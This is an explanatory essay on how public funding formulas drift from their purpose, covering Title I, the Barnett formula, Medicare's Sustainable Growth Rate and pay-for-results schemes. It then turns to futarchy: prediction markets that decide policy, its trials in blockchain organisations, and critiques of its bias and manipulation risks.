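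Title I uses each state's average spending per pupil as a stand-in for local costs. Supporters argued that teaching a child costs more in some states. Opponents replied that rich states spend more because they are rich, so the adjustment sends federal money to the places that need it least. Congress later limited how far the factor could vary. *Analysis of the Elementary and Secondary Education Act Title I-A Allocation Formulas*, also from the Congressional Research Service, estimates that counts of children explain 95% of the variance in districts' grants and state spending explains less than 1%. Most of that variance probably arises because big districts have more poor children than small ones, so the spending factor can still matter a good deal to what a state gets per child.

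Floors are popular because the people who benefit notice them, while the people who pay for them hardly do. Suppose 100 districts each received £1 million last year from a fixed pot, and five have since lost enough pupils to reduce their share to £800,000. Keeping those five at £1 million costs £1 million in total, which takes about £10,500, or roughly 1%, from each of the other 95. The Congressional Research Service found this pattern in Title I, where floors for small states and for districts with falling entitlements bring relatively large gains to those who qualify and relatively small losses to everyone else. These floors don't necessarily help the programme meet its stated aim of sending money to places with concentrated poverty.

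### Two chambers, four formulas

Title I now has four formulas. The original one, Basic Grants, dates from 1965, and Congress added Concentration Grants in the 1970s to send more to the poorest areas. In the early 1990s the Senate wanted to replace both with a new formula, and the House had designed a different one. The two chambers couldn't agree on which to adopt or whether to abolish the old ones, so they kept all four. The two newer formulas received no money until 2002. By 2018 each distributed 25% of the funds, compared with 41% for Basic Grants and 9% for Concentration Grants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Allocation of Funds Under Title I-A*.

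The two newer formulas contain a further compromise. Rural districts may have a high percentage of poor children but few of them, whereas cities have large numbers. Congress therefore wrote one scale of weights based on percentages and another based on numbers, and each district uses whichever gives it more. A simplified version shows what happens:

- Percentage scale: poor children count as 1 each until they make up 20% of the district's children, and as 4 each beyond that.
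- Numbers scale: the first 2,000 poor children count as 1 each, and the rest as 3 each.

A rural district with 1,000 children, 400 of them poor, does best on the percentage scale, where its poor children count as 200 + 200 × 4 = 1,000, or 2.5 each. A city with 400,000 children, 100,000 of them poor, does best on the numbers scale, where they count as 2,000 + 98,000 × 3 = 296,000, or 2.96 each. The city gets more per poor child even though its poverty rate is lower, at 25% compared with 40%. The real scales have more steps, but the Congressional Research Service finds the same result in general. Large districts can apply the numbers scale's top weight to most of their poor children, which gives them an advantage even though the percentage scale's higher weights seem to favor rural areas.

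Few people could have seen this by reading the statute, and adding formulas made the programme harder to understand. But the additional formulas did improve the targeting of Title I money somewhat, and the two newest appear to target it best.

### Three routes to drift

A formula can move away from its purpose in three ways. The world may change while the terms stay fixed, for example when people leave a region whose share still depends on an old census. Exceptions may accumulate until they matter more than the rule. Or people may change their behaviour to raise the number that determines their funding. The effects of the first two usually show up in public accounts, but the third is harder to detect because it distorts the figures an auditor would check.

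### Barnett: equal increases from unequal starting points

The Barnett formula, named after Joel Barnett, the minister then in charge of public spending, was supposed to be temporary. The Treasury first used it for Scotland in 1978, and then for Northern Ireland and Wales, to avoid haggling over their budgets every year. Nearly fifty years later it still determines most of the change in the block grants that pay for services such as health and education. In 2024/25 the grants came to £45 billion for Scotland, £20 billion for Wales and £18 billion for Northern Ireland, according to the Institute for Government's *Barnett formula*.

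The formula applies only to the yearly change in each grant. Keep (2024), in *The Barnett formula and fiscal devolution*, a briefing for the House of Commons, sets it out as a multiplication:

change in grant = change in the English budget × share of those services that are devolved × population relative to England

If health spending in England rises by £100 million, Scotland gets £100 million × 99.5% × 9.67% = £9.6 million. Each nation receives about as much extra per head as England. But the three nations already had higher spending per head than England when the Treasury began using the formula, so equal increases per head narrow the gap in percentage terms.

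| | Devolved nation, per head | England, per head | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 120 | 100 | 1.20 |
| After increases of 100 | 220 | 200 | 1.10 |
| After increases of 300 | 420 | 400 | 1.05 |

The ratio can reach 1.10 without any minister announcing it or any parliament voting for it. The increases are in cash terms, so inflation can produce much of this convergence, known as the "Barnett squeeze", even if services don't grow.

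The squeeze has been much weaker in practice, partly because the formula takes account of population when it divides the yearly change but doesn't adjust the existing grant. Suppose England's population grows from 1,000 to 1,070 and its spending grows from 100,000 to 107,000, so that spending per head stays at 100. A nation with a constant population of 50 spends 120 a head, or 6,000 in all. It receives 50/1,070 of the extra 7,000, which is 327. Its spending per head rises to 126.5, which takes it from 1.20 to 1.265 times England's. This is roughly what happened in the 2010s, when England's population grew by 6.8% and Wales's by 1.2%.

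Old population figures had a similar effect. Until 1992 the Treasury used estimates from 1976, although Scotland's population was shrinking relative to England's. An earlier formula, which the Chancellor George Goschen introduced in 1888, kept its original population shares until 1959, by which time Scotland was getting more than its population justified.

Spending cuts reverse the squeeze. If both places in the table lose 10 a head from the starting position, they end up with 110 and 90, a ratio of 1.22. Governments have also allocated money outside the formula. In 2017 the minority Conservative government gave Northern Ireland extra money as part of a deal for the Democratic Unionist Party's support.

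The Holtham Commission found that the gap between Welsh and English spending on the relevant services had roughly halved in the decade after Wales got its own assembly in 1999. Brogaard and Phillips estimate that the gap then widened, with funding per person in Wales rising from 117.5% of the English level in 2010–11 to 124.5% in 2019–20, and they forecast a fall to 120.7% by 2028–29. They are puzzled that the gap didn't narrow again between 2019–20 and 2024–25, when English spending grew fastest, so the formula's simple arithmetic evidently doesn't give reliable forecasts.

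In December 2016 the British and Welsh governments agreed on a floor for Welsh funding per person of 115% of the English level. Since 2018–19 the Treasury has multiplied Wales's share of each change by 1.05, which slows the fall towards that floor but doesn't stop it. If an English budget of £8,000 a head rises by £400, or 5%, a Welsh budget of £10,000 a head rises by £420, or 4.2%. Once Welsh funding falls to 115% of the English level, the Treasury will multiply by 1.15 instead. Wales will then get £115 more per head for every £100 more that England gets, so the ratio should settle near 1.15 instead of 1. Northern Ireland obtained a similar arrangement in 2024, with a floor of 124%, but Scotland has no floor.

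The Welsh floor is based on the Holtham Commission's estimate of need, which uses data from the late 2000s. If need has changed since then, the floor meant to correct for drift is itself out of date. It is also unclear how far current funding exceeds the estimate. By the Treasury's method, Wales received 124.5% of English funding per person in 2024–25, about £1.5 billion a year more than the top of the commission's range. A second method, based on recorded spending, gives 115%, or perhaps a few points more after corrections. Brogaard and Phillips want the two governments to find out why the methods disagree and to commission a new assessment of need.

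House of Lords committees recommended replacing the formula in 2009 and again in 2015. In July 2025 the minister responsible, Darren Jones, told MPs that he had no plans to review it and praised it as "simple and efficient", according to Hansard's *Barnett Formula* (2025). Scotland is an obvious obstacle to replacing it. The Institute for Fiscal Studies estimated that Scotland's grant per person in 2019–20 was 129% of comparable English spending, and Brogaard and Phillips regard the gap between Scottish funding and assessed need as very large. A formula based on need would probably replace a slow squeeze that few voters notice with a visible cut that they could attribute to a minister.

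### How Congress postponed a pay cut for twelve years

The Barnett formula drifted mainly because populations and budgets changed. Congress repeatedly made exceptions that disabled a formula used in Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people and some people with disabilities.

Medicare's fee for each service is a number of units, which a committee of doctors helps to set, multiplied by a single dollar amount. This formula controls the price of each service but not how many services doctors provide, so in 1997 Congress adopted the Sustainable Growth Rate, a target for total spending on doctors' services since April 1996. The target grew with doctors' fees, the number of patients and national income per head, and was adjusted for changes in the law. If total spending exceeded the target, the dollar amount would fall for everyone until spending was back on target.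 The cut applied equally to all doctors, so a surgeon who avoided needless operations lost the fees for those operations and also had the remaining fees cut.

The formula looked harmless at first, because the economy was booming and the target grew quickly. Fees rose by 5.5% in 2000 and 5.0% in 2001, more than twice the rise in doctors' costs. Then growth slowed while spending on doctors accelerated. The 4.8% cut of 2002 took effect, and from 2003 Congress overrode every cut. These figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Physician Payment Updates and the Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) System*:

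| Period | Change under the formula | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | −4.8% | −4.8% |
| 2003 | −4.4% | +1.4% |
| 2005 | −3.3% | +1.5% |
| 2007 | −5.0% | 0% |
| January–June 2008 | −10.1% | +0.5% |
| January–February 2010 | −21.3% | 0% |
| 2013 | −26.5% | 0% |
| January–March 2014 | −20.1% | +0.5% |

The pending cut grew because Congress changed the fees but not the spending target, so each postponement added to the overspending that later cuts had to recover. The statute limited the adjustment to 7% a year. This limit at first kept the cuts to around 3 to 5% after the allowance for doctors' rising costs, but it also meant that recovering the money would take longer and longer.

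Starting in 2006, Congress wrote each postponement so that, when it expired, officials had to calculate fees as if it had never existed. Suppose the formula requires a 5% cut every year and Congress freezes fees at 100 each time. After one postponement, fees must fall to 100 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25, a cut of 9.75%. After two postponements the cut is 14.3%, and after three it is 18.5%. The cuts the formula actually required, 10.1% in 2008 and 21.3% in 2010, were a little higher, partly because Congress had also granted small increases.

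Congress passed 17 of these laws between 2003 and April 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) and Medicare Physician Payments* (2015). Some lasted only a month. Congress needed five to cover 2010, and three times that year a law expired before Congress had passed the next one.

Almost everyone in Congress came to dislike the formula, but budget rules made it expensive to abolish. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills, has to assume that existing law will take effect. Its forecasts therefore included deep cuts that few people expected, and any bill to cancel them appeared to add to the deficit. In July 2012 the office estimated that freezing doctors' fees for ten years would cost $273 billion. Seven months later its estimate was $138 billion, mainly because spending on doctors had slowed. Postponing the cuts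 for a short time looked much cheaper, so Congress kept doing that.

The formula may still have held fees down. The increases that Congress passed from 2003 to 2014 add up to only about 9%. Each negotiation started from a threatened cut, which made a freeze look like a victory for doctors. This explanation is plausible, but nobody can observe what Congress would have paid without the threat.

In 2015 Congress repealed the formula just before it would have cut payments by 21.2%. The replacement law, MACRA, fixed the yearly updates in advance, at between 0 and 0.5% until 2025 and slightly more afterwards. It also added payments for measured quality. KFF's *What to Know About How Medicare Pays Physicians* (2025) reports that these updates don't vary with economic conditions, and that Congress has added several temporary increases since 2021. One of them, worth 2.5%, covers only 2026. Its expiry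 accounts for most of the 2.31% average cut that Medicare has announced for 2027, according to KFF's *Medicare Physician Payments* (2026).

Doctors again have a cut to lobby against each winter, though it is far smaller than before and no longer compounds. In January 2026 Congress's advisory commission on Medicare voted to recommend raising doctors' payments by an extra 0.5%, as the American Medical Association, the doctors' main lobby, reported in *MedPAC signals need to bolster Medicare physician payments* (2026). The old formula set a target that was too strict for Congress to enforce, but the fixed updates are also flawed because they don't adjust to what medicine costs.

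### Paying for results

MACRA also raises or lowers many doctors' fees based on their scores on quality measures, by up to 9% in 2025. A formula that pays for results instead of need gives people a much stronger reason to change the numbers. A city can't easily become poorer to get a bigger grant, but a doctor or a college can often find a way to score better.

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in the 1970s that the more decisions depend on a social statistic, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the work it was meant to monitor. Goodhart's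 law can hold without any dishonesty. If exam results reflect learning because nobody drills for the exam, they will reflect it less well once teachers start drilling.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 why strong rewards can do harm even when the measure is accurate. Suppose a college's staff divide 40 hours a week between getting students through their courses, which the state can measure, and teaching them well, which it can't. With flat pay, they care equally about both and spend 20 hours on each. If the value to the public is the two amounts of time multiplied together, it is 20 × 20 = 400.

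Now suppose the state pays for each student who passes. The staff divide their time to maximise a√x + √y, where x is the hours spent on passing, y is the hours spent on good teaching, and a measures how much passing matters to them. If the payment raises a from 1 to 2, they spend four times as long on passing as on good teaching. The split becomes 32 hours and 8, and the value falls from 400 to 256. Passes go up and the college looks better, but the public is worse off. To bring the value back to 400, the payment would also have to get the staff to work ten more hours, making the split 40 and 10.

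In Holmström and Milgrom's most extreme case, the staff don't mind how they divide their time, so any reward for the measured task leads them to stop doing the unmeasured one. Flat pay is then better than paying for results. Holmström and Milgrom also showed that rewards work well when the tasks don't compete for the same effort or when the state can measure everything it cares about.

England's health service tried strong rewards and punishments in the early 2000s. The government rated each hospital and ambulance service from zero to three stars, mostly on a few targets, and managers of services with no stars risked losing their jobs. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood examined the results in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006). If the figures were right, the share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004.

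Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and inspectors found that about a third of the services had "corrected" response times to meet the target. The services also defined "life-threatening" differently, and the share of emergency calls they classed that way ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Some ambulances waited outside hospitals with patients on board, because the four-hour clock started only when the patients went in. At one eye hospital, staff met the target for new patients by cancelling or delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, twenty-five patients lost some of their sight over two years. The eye hospital case fits Holmström and Milgrom's model almost exactly.

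Bevan and Hood complained that the government had never audited the figures well enough for anyone to know how much of the improvement was real. Carol Propper and her colleagues provided a better test in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2010), which compared England with Scotland, where managers faced no such regime. They found that the English targets shortened waits for planned treatment without drawing effort away from less closely watched care or leaving patients in worse health. Targets probably worked there because long waits were a real and widely recognized problem, and hospitals had room to reduce them. The study doesn't cover ambulances, where the evidence of false reporting was strong.

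American states have had less success with paying colleges for results. David Tandberg and Nicholas Hillman (2014) compared states that used performance funding between 1990 and 2010 with states that didn't. On average, performance funding had no effect on the number of bachelor's degrees, although a small positive effect appeared from the seventh year in states that kept the policy that long. Many states had dropped it by then, so the late effect comes from an unusual group of states.

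Washington State began paying its two-year colleges for students' progress in 2007. Hillman, Tandberg and Fryar (2015) found that the colleges then awarded more short certificates than similar colleges elsewhere, but no more associate degrees. The certificates take less time to complete, and many do little for a graduate's earnings. In Indiana, Umbricht and colleagues (2017) found no increase in graduates, but universities became more selective, which is an easy way to raise a graduation rate without improving teaching.

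Supporters reply that most states put too little money at stake. Jason Ward and Ben Ost (2021) tested this in Ohio and Tennessee, which tie nearly all state funding for colleges to performance, and found no evidence of better academic results there either. A larger reward doesn't help if colleges don't know how to help more students graduate, or if the easiest way to score well is to admit different students.

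### Are ministers any better?

None of this would matter much if politicians divided money worse without a formula. In 2019 British ministers chose which English towns could bid for a new Towns Fund. Officials had ranked 541 towns by need and potential. Ministers accepted all 40 of the top-priority towns and picked 61 of the other 501. *The Pork Barrel Politics of the Towns Fund* (Hanretty, 2021) found that they favoured towns in marginal Conservative seats. The Barnett formula may give Scotland too much, but ministers cannot use it to reward a single marginal constituency.

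*Does Delegation of Fiscal Policy to an Independent Agency Make a Difference?* (Stuti Khemani, 2007) makes a more direct comparison. India's central government gave its states some grants that politicians could influence and others that an independent commission recommended, largely by formula. From the early 1970s to the mid-1990s, the grants under political control favoured states that mattered to the ruling party. The commission's grants did not, and they partly offset the bias. This supports using formulas, but the commission was also independent, so the study can't separate the effect of the formula from the effect of who wrote it.

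Ghana's experience suggests that it matters a lot who writes the formula. The country divides a large fund among local districts by a formula that parliament approves every year. Afua Banful (2011) found that districts with close votes in the previous presidential election still received more, and that politicians favoured them by changing the formula's indicators and weights.

A written rule at least gives the losers something definite to contest. In 2007 the Treasury classed all spending on the London Olympics as benefiting the whole United Kingdom, so the devolved governments got no share of it under the Barnett formula. They argued that some of the money was for transport and regeneration in East London, which would have earned them a share if it had not been labelled as Olympic spending. They raised a formal dispute, and in 2011 they won £16 million for Scotland, £8.9 million for Wales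 and £5.4 million for Northern Ireland. According to Keep, the Treasury usually decides how the formula applies, and in theory it can change the formula as it wishes, because it isn't in any statute.

Ghana's politicians could have used the yearly revisions to correct an outdated count, but the revisions also let them reward swing districts. Britain has barely changed the Barnett formula, which has made such favouritism difficult but has allowed population change to distort the grants for decades. A government that wants to keep its formula up to date must let someone revise it and check how that person uses the power.

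## Can betting markets choose policies?

Robin Hanson's futarchy would move the choice of policies from ministers and people who write formulas to bettors, who lose money when they are wrong. Voters would still choose the goals through their elected representatives. Hanson proposed the design in a 2000 draft, *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, expanded it in 2007, and published it in the *Journal of Political Philosophy* in 2013.

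Hanson argues that bad policies often survive even though somebody knows they are bad, and that markets pay such people to speak up. Betting markets came closer than the major opinion polls to the results of American presidential elections in 451 of 596 comparisons. They also beat Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of its own printer sales six times out of eight. Hanson concedes that nobody had compared markets directly with academic advice. The traders in those markets were forecasting events that their bets didn't decide. Most of the objections to futarchy arise because its bets determine which policies are adopted.

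### How a price becomes a law

Parliament would first define a measure of national welfare, which Hanson calls GDP+. It might combine national income with things such as lifespan, leisure and the environment, and an official agency would calculate it after the fact. Suppose the agency gives the country a score between 0 and 1, and a contract pays that fraction of a dollar. When somebody proposes charging drivers by the mile, two markets in the contract open. Trades in one stand only if the road charge becomes law, and trades in the other stand only if it doesn't. Once the decision is made, the trades that don't stand are refunded.

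Say the contract costs 62 cents in the market with the road charge and 60 cents in the market without it. A trader who thinks 62 cents is too low buys 1,000 contracts for $620:

| What happens | Trader receives | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| No road charge | $620 refund | 0 |
| Road charge, score of 0.65 | $650 | +$30 |
| Road charge, score of 0.58 | $580 | −$40 |

The trade is refunded if the road charge isn't adopted, so the trader only has to consider futures in which it is. The price is therefore an estimate of welfare in those futures. Hanson writes this as E[W|N], the expected welfare W given the new policy N, and compares it with E[W|Q], expected welfare under the status quo Q. If the first is clearly higher, the proposal becomes law. Here the estimates are 0.62 with the charge and 0.60 without it, so the per-mile charge becomes law without a vote by politicians.

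In Hanson's example, "clearly" could mean that the gap between the two prices is at least twice the spread between the best offers to buy and to sell, in both markets, in each of two consecutive weeks. With spreads of half a cent, a two-cent gap would be enough. Anyone could pay $100,000 to propose a law, and would receive $1 million if it passed. A further market could veto the law. Its traders would bet on welfare as parliament will define it a year later, so those who spot a flaw in the current definition could bet that parliament will fix it. Courts could also reject a proposal that breached constitutional rights or interfered with how the agency measures welfare.

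Hanson accepts that the welfare measure is subject to Goodhart's law, since policies could raise the measured score without raising real welfare. His remedy is to measure more things, even badly. Independent commissions could rank city centres for beauty, for example. A teacher paid by test scores neglects whatever the tests miss, but traders only predict outcomes, so he sees no harm in rewarding them on a noisy measure. This addresses the traders' incentives, but the people who draft proposals would still have an incentive to write laws that please the commissions.

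Hanson suggested starting small, with a company that lets prices decide whether to sack its chief executive, and then trying a government agency such as a central bank. Each week three markets would price the bank's goal, one assuming a rise in interest rates, one a cut, and one no change. The goal might be growth minus unemployment minus inflation, added up over forty quarters. These markets could replace the bank's expertise, but a goal that rewards growth and jobs may bring back the temptation to create surprise inflation. In his first draft, Hanson concedes that futarchy doesn't seem to solve the problem of keeping promises, though he doubts that it makes it worse.

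### The trials so far

No government is known to have bound itself to follow such a market. The American government came closest with the Policy Analysis Market, which Hanson helped to design. Traders would have bet on events in the Middle East conditional on what the United States did there, and officials could have taken the prices as advice. Opponents called it "Terrorism Futures", and it was cancelled by the end of July 2003.

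The trials since then have come mostly from the cryptocurrency world, where Ethereum Foundation (2014) explained the two markets and the cancelled trades. Many projects there are decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members hold tokens, usually vote with them, and share a treasury that software can pay out of. The token's market price gives a DAO a ready-made measure of its own welfare, whereas a country would have to build one.

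MetaDAO, which runs on the Solana blockchain, uses market prices instead of votes to decide on proposals. Solana Compass' *What is Futarchy?* summarises an interview in which MetaDAO's founder, who goes by Proph3t, described the rules. Each proposal contains an instruction to the software, typically to move funds. Traders then buy and sell MetaDAO's token for five days in a "pass" market and a "fail" market. The software averages the price in each market over time, so a last-minute burst of buying has little effect. It carries out the proposal if the average pass price is higher than the average fail price. A system of this kind can also require the pass price to be higher by a set margin, such as 2%.

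Few other projects have followed. Sanctum, a start-up, was the first on Solana to adopt MetaDAO's system fully, and its first market drew over 200 trades in three hours, according to Blockworks' *Futarchy needs 'one great success' to become Solana's go-to governance model*. Two better-known projects, Jito and Drift, tried some form of it but also kept pages on an ordinary token-voting platform.

In the best-known story about MetaDAO, Ben Hawkins, who worked for the Solana Foundation, tried to buy a decision. He proposed to buy $50,000 worth of tokens from the treasury. According to Proph3t, who founded the system, Hawkins then spent $250,000 in the pass market to push up the price, other traders sold to him, and the proposal failed. Proph3t tells this as proof that rich people can't simply buy the result, though as founder he has a reason to like the story. Blockworks explains that only trades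 in the winning market go through, so Hawkins presumably got his money back. The episode shows that other traders stopped this attempt, but also that a failed attempt costs little.

Proph3t also admits that because a token's value can double or halve in five days, few people will bother to trade on a proposal that might add 5% to it. National welfare is less volatile, but a single road charge would also change it by far less than 5%. In the same interview, Hanson suggests using narrower measures, so that a shipping department, for example, has its own.

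In *Futarchy in Decentralized Science*, Weidener and Shilina (2025) simulated what futarchy would have chosen on past proposals from VitaDAO, a group that funds research. Every simulated choice went the same way as the real one. They read this as a sign of compatibility, but if futarchy would have changed nothing, it is hard to see why VitaDAO should adopt it.

### Optimism's grants contest

The most informative trial took place in 2025 at Optimism, which runs a family of linked blockchains called the Superchain. Optimism tested whether markets would allocate grants better than its Grants Council, a committee. Each would pick five projects to receive 100,000 OP, Optimism's own token. The grants were meant to increase the value of assets deposited with projects on the Superchain. Forecasters bet play money on how much each project's deposits would grow if it got a grant, and the best could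 win real tokens.

Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* describes a trial in which 430 forecasters made 5,898 trades on 22 projects over about three weeks, after the organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots. Nearly nine in ten of the forecasters had never taken part in Optimism's governance. The forecasters and the council both chose Rocket Pool and SuperForm, which left three other choices each to compare. After 84 days, deposits at the forecasters' picks had grown by about $32.5 million more than at the council's.

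That lead came mainly from a single project, Balancer & Beets. The council had ranked it sixth, one point short of its top five, so a slightly higher score from one council member might have erased much of the difference. The forecasters picked the two projects that grew most, but also the worst performer among the projects either side selected. The council's picks were closer to the middle.

The forecasts were far too high. Forecasters expected the five projects they picked to gain about $239 million in deposits combined, but the actual gain was about $31 million, according to a commenter on the findings. Optimism also puts the error at roughly $200 million. Forecasters bet with play money, so they lost no real money by guessing much too high, and some probably bet to win a grant for their favourite project. The ranking, which can be good even when every number is wrong, was also shaky.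 Rocket Pool, the top choice, was expected to gain $59 million and stayed at zero, though there had been some confusion over which deposits counted.

One reply to the findings also objected, fairly, that the council had received little more than names on a spreadsheet, when its skill lies in examining detailed plans, and that a random draw would have been a better comparison. The organisers answered that the council had been free to run its usual process.

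Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* examined whether the grants had an effect. Projects that won a grant from the forecasters at first seemed to have grown more because of it, but the effect was no longer statistically significant after accounting for each project's earlier growth. The analysis relies on the cut-off between fifth and sixth place, where the forecasts were almost identical (0.41237 against 0.41201) but only the fifth project got a grant from the forecasters. However, the sixth project, Silo, appears in Optimism's own list of council awards with the same 100,000 OP, as do four more of the 17 projects that the analysis treats as having no grant. The comparison could therefore easily have missed a real effect.

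The contest also left out half of Hanson's design. Forecasters estimated how much a project would grow with a grant, but not how much it would grow without one. A project that was about to grow quickly anyway would score very well, so even perfect forecasts would not have shown Optimism where its money would make a difference.

### Two coins

Adding the missing market doesn't fully solve this problem, because the refunds distort what people are willing to pay. A pseudonymous blogger called Dynomight showed this with a thought experiment:

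- Coin A lands heads 60% of the time.
- Coin B is a trick coin. There is a 59% chance that it always lands heads and a 41% chance that it always lands tails.

People trade contracts on two coins. Each contract pays $1 if its coin lands heads. When trading ends, the organiser flips the coin whose contract has the higher price and refunds all bets on the other. A day before trading ends, everybody learns what kind of coin B is.

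Coin A is the better choice by one percentage point. But a trader could buy a contract on coin B for 90 cents before the announcement. If B always lands heads, its price jumps, the organiser flips it, and the trader makes 10 cents. If B always lands tails, its price collapses, the organiser flips A instead, and the trader gets the 90 cents back. The expected profit is 0.59 × 10 = 5.9 cents, with almost no risk of loss. The same trade would make money even if B had only a 30% chance of always landing heads, so the price is a very poor guide to which coin is better.

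Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money betting site Manifold, ran the experiment. Coin B's price climbed to about 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*. Another user opened extra markets to try to close the gap, but they didn't help. But the prices were right by the end, when coin B's nature was known, as Dynomight acknowledges in a passage Hanson quotes in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*.

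Hanson calls this problem decision selection bias. It is the gap between the outcome traders expect if a policy goes ahead and the outcome the policy would cause. For coin B, the gap was about 31 cents. The gap appears when decision-makers use information that came out after traders set the price, as often happens in public decisions. If ministers close a hospital only after reading confidential reports that it is failing, traders will expect poor health wherever ministers close hospitals, and the price will count against closure even where closure would save lives.

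Hanson had already described this problem and two remedies in his 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*. The remedies are to let people with inside information trade, so that prices reflect what they know, and to make sure everyone knows exactly when the decision will come. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he adds that it is better still to have the price, measured over a short period, determine the decision, so that no new information can arrive between the two. He also thinks serious cases of the problem are rare.

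Dynomight has a harder version, in which nobody knows when the decision will come. Each day the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. A 1 ends trading at once, and a 2 reveals coin B's nature. Either is equally likely to come first, so a contract on B is worth

price = ½ × 0.59 + ½ × (0.59 + 0.41 × price)

which works out at about 74 cents. If trading ends first, the organiser flips the worse coin. Hanson agrees that this price is badly biased. He would hold a separate market just before each possible decision, with three options: flip A, flip B, or wait. That works on paper, but a government that hadn't made up its mind would need a fresh market every day, with enough traders in each.

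### Can traders create the bias themselves?

Hanson's remedies address cases where officials know more than the traders. Some critics reply that traders also know different things from one another, so each can still learn something new from a decision based on prices.

Suppose a government could host a world's fair that would cost the country 1 point of welfare out of 100. The economy is equally likely to turn out well, for a score of 60, or badly, for a score of 40, and each trader has a few scraps of evidence about which it will be. Suppose also that showy projects tend to win approval when traders are confident, so that the fair gets approved 90% of the time if the economy is heading for good times and 10% of the time if it isn't. The two prices are then:

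- With the fair: 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 40 − 1 = 57
- Without the fair: 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 40 = 42

The fair wins by 15 points even though it does harm. A trader who knows this can't profit by betting against it, because approval really does coincide with good times. A bank rescue would have the opposite problem. If markets approve rescues mainly when a crisis is coming, the price with a rescue will be low, however much good the rescue would do.

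Random decisions are supposed to break this link, since a coin toss is unrelated to the economy, but a few of them barely change the prices. If a coin toss settles 5% of cases, the chance of approval in good times falls from 0.9 to 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.025 = 0.88. The price becomes 56.6 with the harmful fair and 42.4 without it, a gap of more than 14 points. A coin would have to settle about 94% of cases before the price with the fair fell below the price without it. Hanson's proposal would override fewer decisions, because it would only reject 5% of the changes that the market had approved. This removes the same share of approvals in good times and bad, so the price with the fair stays at 57. He accepts that the estimates for adopted policies could still be biased.

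The critics' argument is weakest where it assumes the 90% figure. If the fair always won by 15 points, it would win in bad times too, and traders could no longer learn anything from its approval. The bias would then depend on what traders imagine a rejection would have meant, and a rich trader who recognized the bias could expect to profit by buying the other side until the fair lost. So the bias probably wouldn't survive among traders who all knew much the same. It is much more plausible when traders know different things, which is unfortunately when a government would most want to consult a market. Hanson hopes to run laboratory experiments, which are badly needed.

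A stricter kind of randomisation would count bets only in cases that a coin toss decides and refund them in all the others. Prices would then have to reflect what the policy causes. But suppose the coin decides only 5% of cases, and a company pushes up the price of its own contract. Trades at that price count only if the coin is tossed and lands in the company's favour, so the company and anyone who bets against it risk their money only one time in forty. Other traders would have little reason to correct the price. Raising the share to half would fix that, but a government could hardly justify closing a hospital on a coin toss to its patients.

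### Can somebody buy a decision?

Hanson has a good answer to the simplest worry about manipulation. If a developer is known to want a stadium and bids up the price of bets in its favor without having any special information, other traders can profit by selling to the developer at the inflated price. Hanson's 2002 model suggests that such a trader does not reduce accuracy as long as the others know how strong the motive is. Accuracy suffers when a trader has both real information and a hidden motive, because the others can't tell which is behind a trade.

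Suspicion of manipulation can lead to worse policy choices. In an experiment by Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, managers could use market prices to choose a policy. When manipulators might be present, managers trusted the prices less and chose worse policies, even if nobody was manipulating the market. This problem arises when markets only advise the people who decide. If the market price determines the policy automatically, the problem goes away, but there is also nobody to notice when the price looks wrong.

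*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a 2026 post on a forum for Ethereum researchers, disputes the assumption that enough people will bet against a bad proposal. Its main example is a consultant who asks a DAO for $1 million for work it doesn't need. Sceptics think the token would be worth $0.98 if the proposal passed and $1.00 if it failed. To pass, the proposal needs a pass price 2% above the fail price, so the consultant must hold the pass price at $1.02, overpaying by 4 cents for every token that others sell. The scheme becomes unprofitable only if they sell more than 25 million tokens. If they sell only 10 million, the consultant spends $400,000 to get $1 million. Many owners won't sell, because they would rather accept a small theft than give up a token they like. If the proposal fails, the consultant's trades are refunded, leaving a loss of little more than the cost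 of submitting it.

In another of the post's examples, traders price everything correctly and the DAO still gives in to a threat. A firm that supplies the DAO with trading funds wants $500,000 for a renewal worth $100,000, and threatens to pull out if it doesn't get it. The threat lowers the fail price from $1.00 to $0.965. The pass price is only $0.99, but that is above the required 0.965 × 1.02 = $0.984, so the firm gets its money. A sensible board might refuse on principle, to discourage similar threats, but a rule that only compares two prices can't.

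Proposers can also be vague on purpose. A sceptic who suspects a confidential deal is bad will hesitate to bet against it if the hidden details might be excellent. Or a proposer can promise work and then do it only if opponents make it too expensive to prop up the price without it. The post concludes that somebody has to screen proposals before trading starts, and that this person could approve their own proposals and block everyone else's.

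One reader replied that the danger is mostly theoretical. If a DAO he knew approved an overpriced hire, he would value its token 5 to 10% lower, because the approval would show that others could rob it too. This discount would make small thefts much harder to push through. The post's author answered that this protection is a case of decision selection bias, since the reader would be pricing what the approval reveals about the DAO as well as the effect of the hire. Both seem to be right, so a futarchy that removed the bias would also lose some of its protection against theft.

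The post's numbers are all invented, and it documents no actual theft. The blackmail example is still convincing because it doesn't depend on traders being few or foolish. The conclusion is less damaging for governments than for DAOs that want to run without anyone in charge, since Hanson's national version always had gatekeepers, including the courts that rule on which proposals are valid and whoever sets the fees. But these gatekeepers would have a great deal of power over which proposals reach the market, and describing futarchy as voters choosing goals and traders choosing policies leaves them out.

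### Who answers for the price?

Suppose the road charge passes and fails badly. Politicians can be questioned about the welfare measure, the agency about its statistics, and the courts about why they let the proposal through. The person who drafted it can say that market prices favoured it. Nobody has to explain the main judgement, that the charge would make the country better off.

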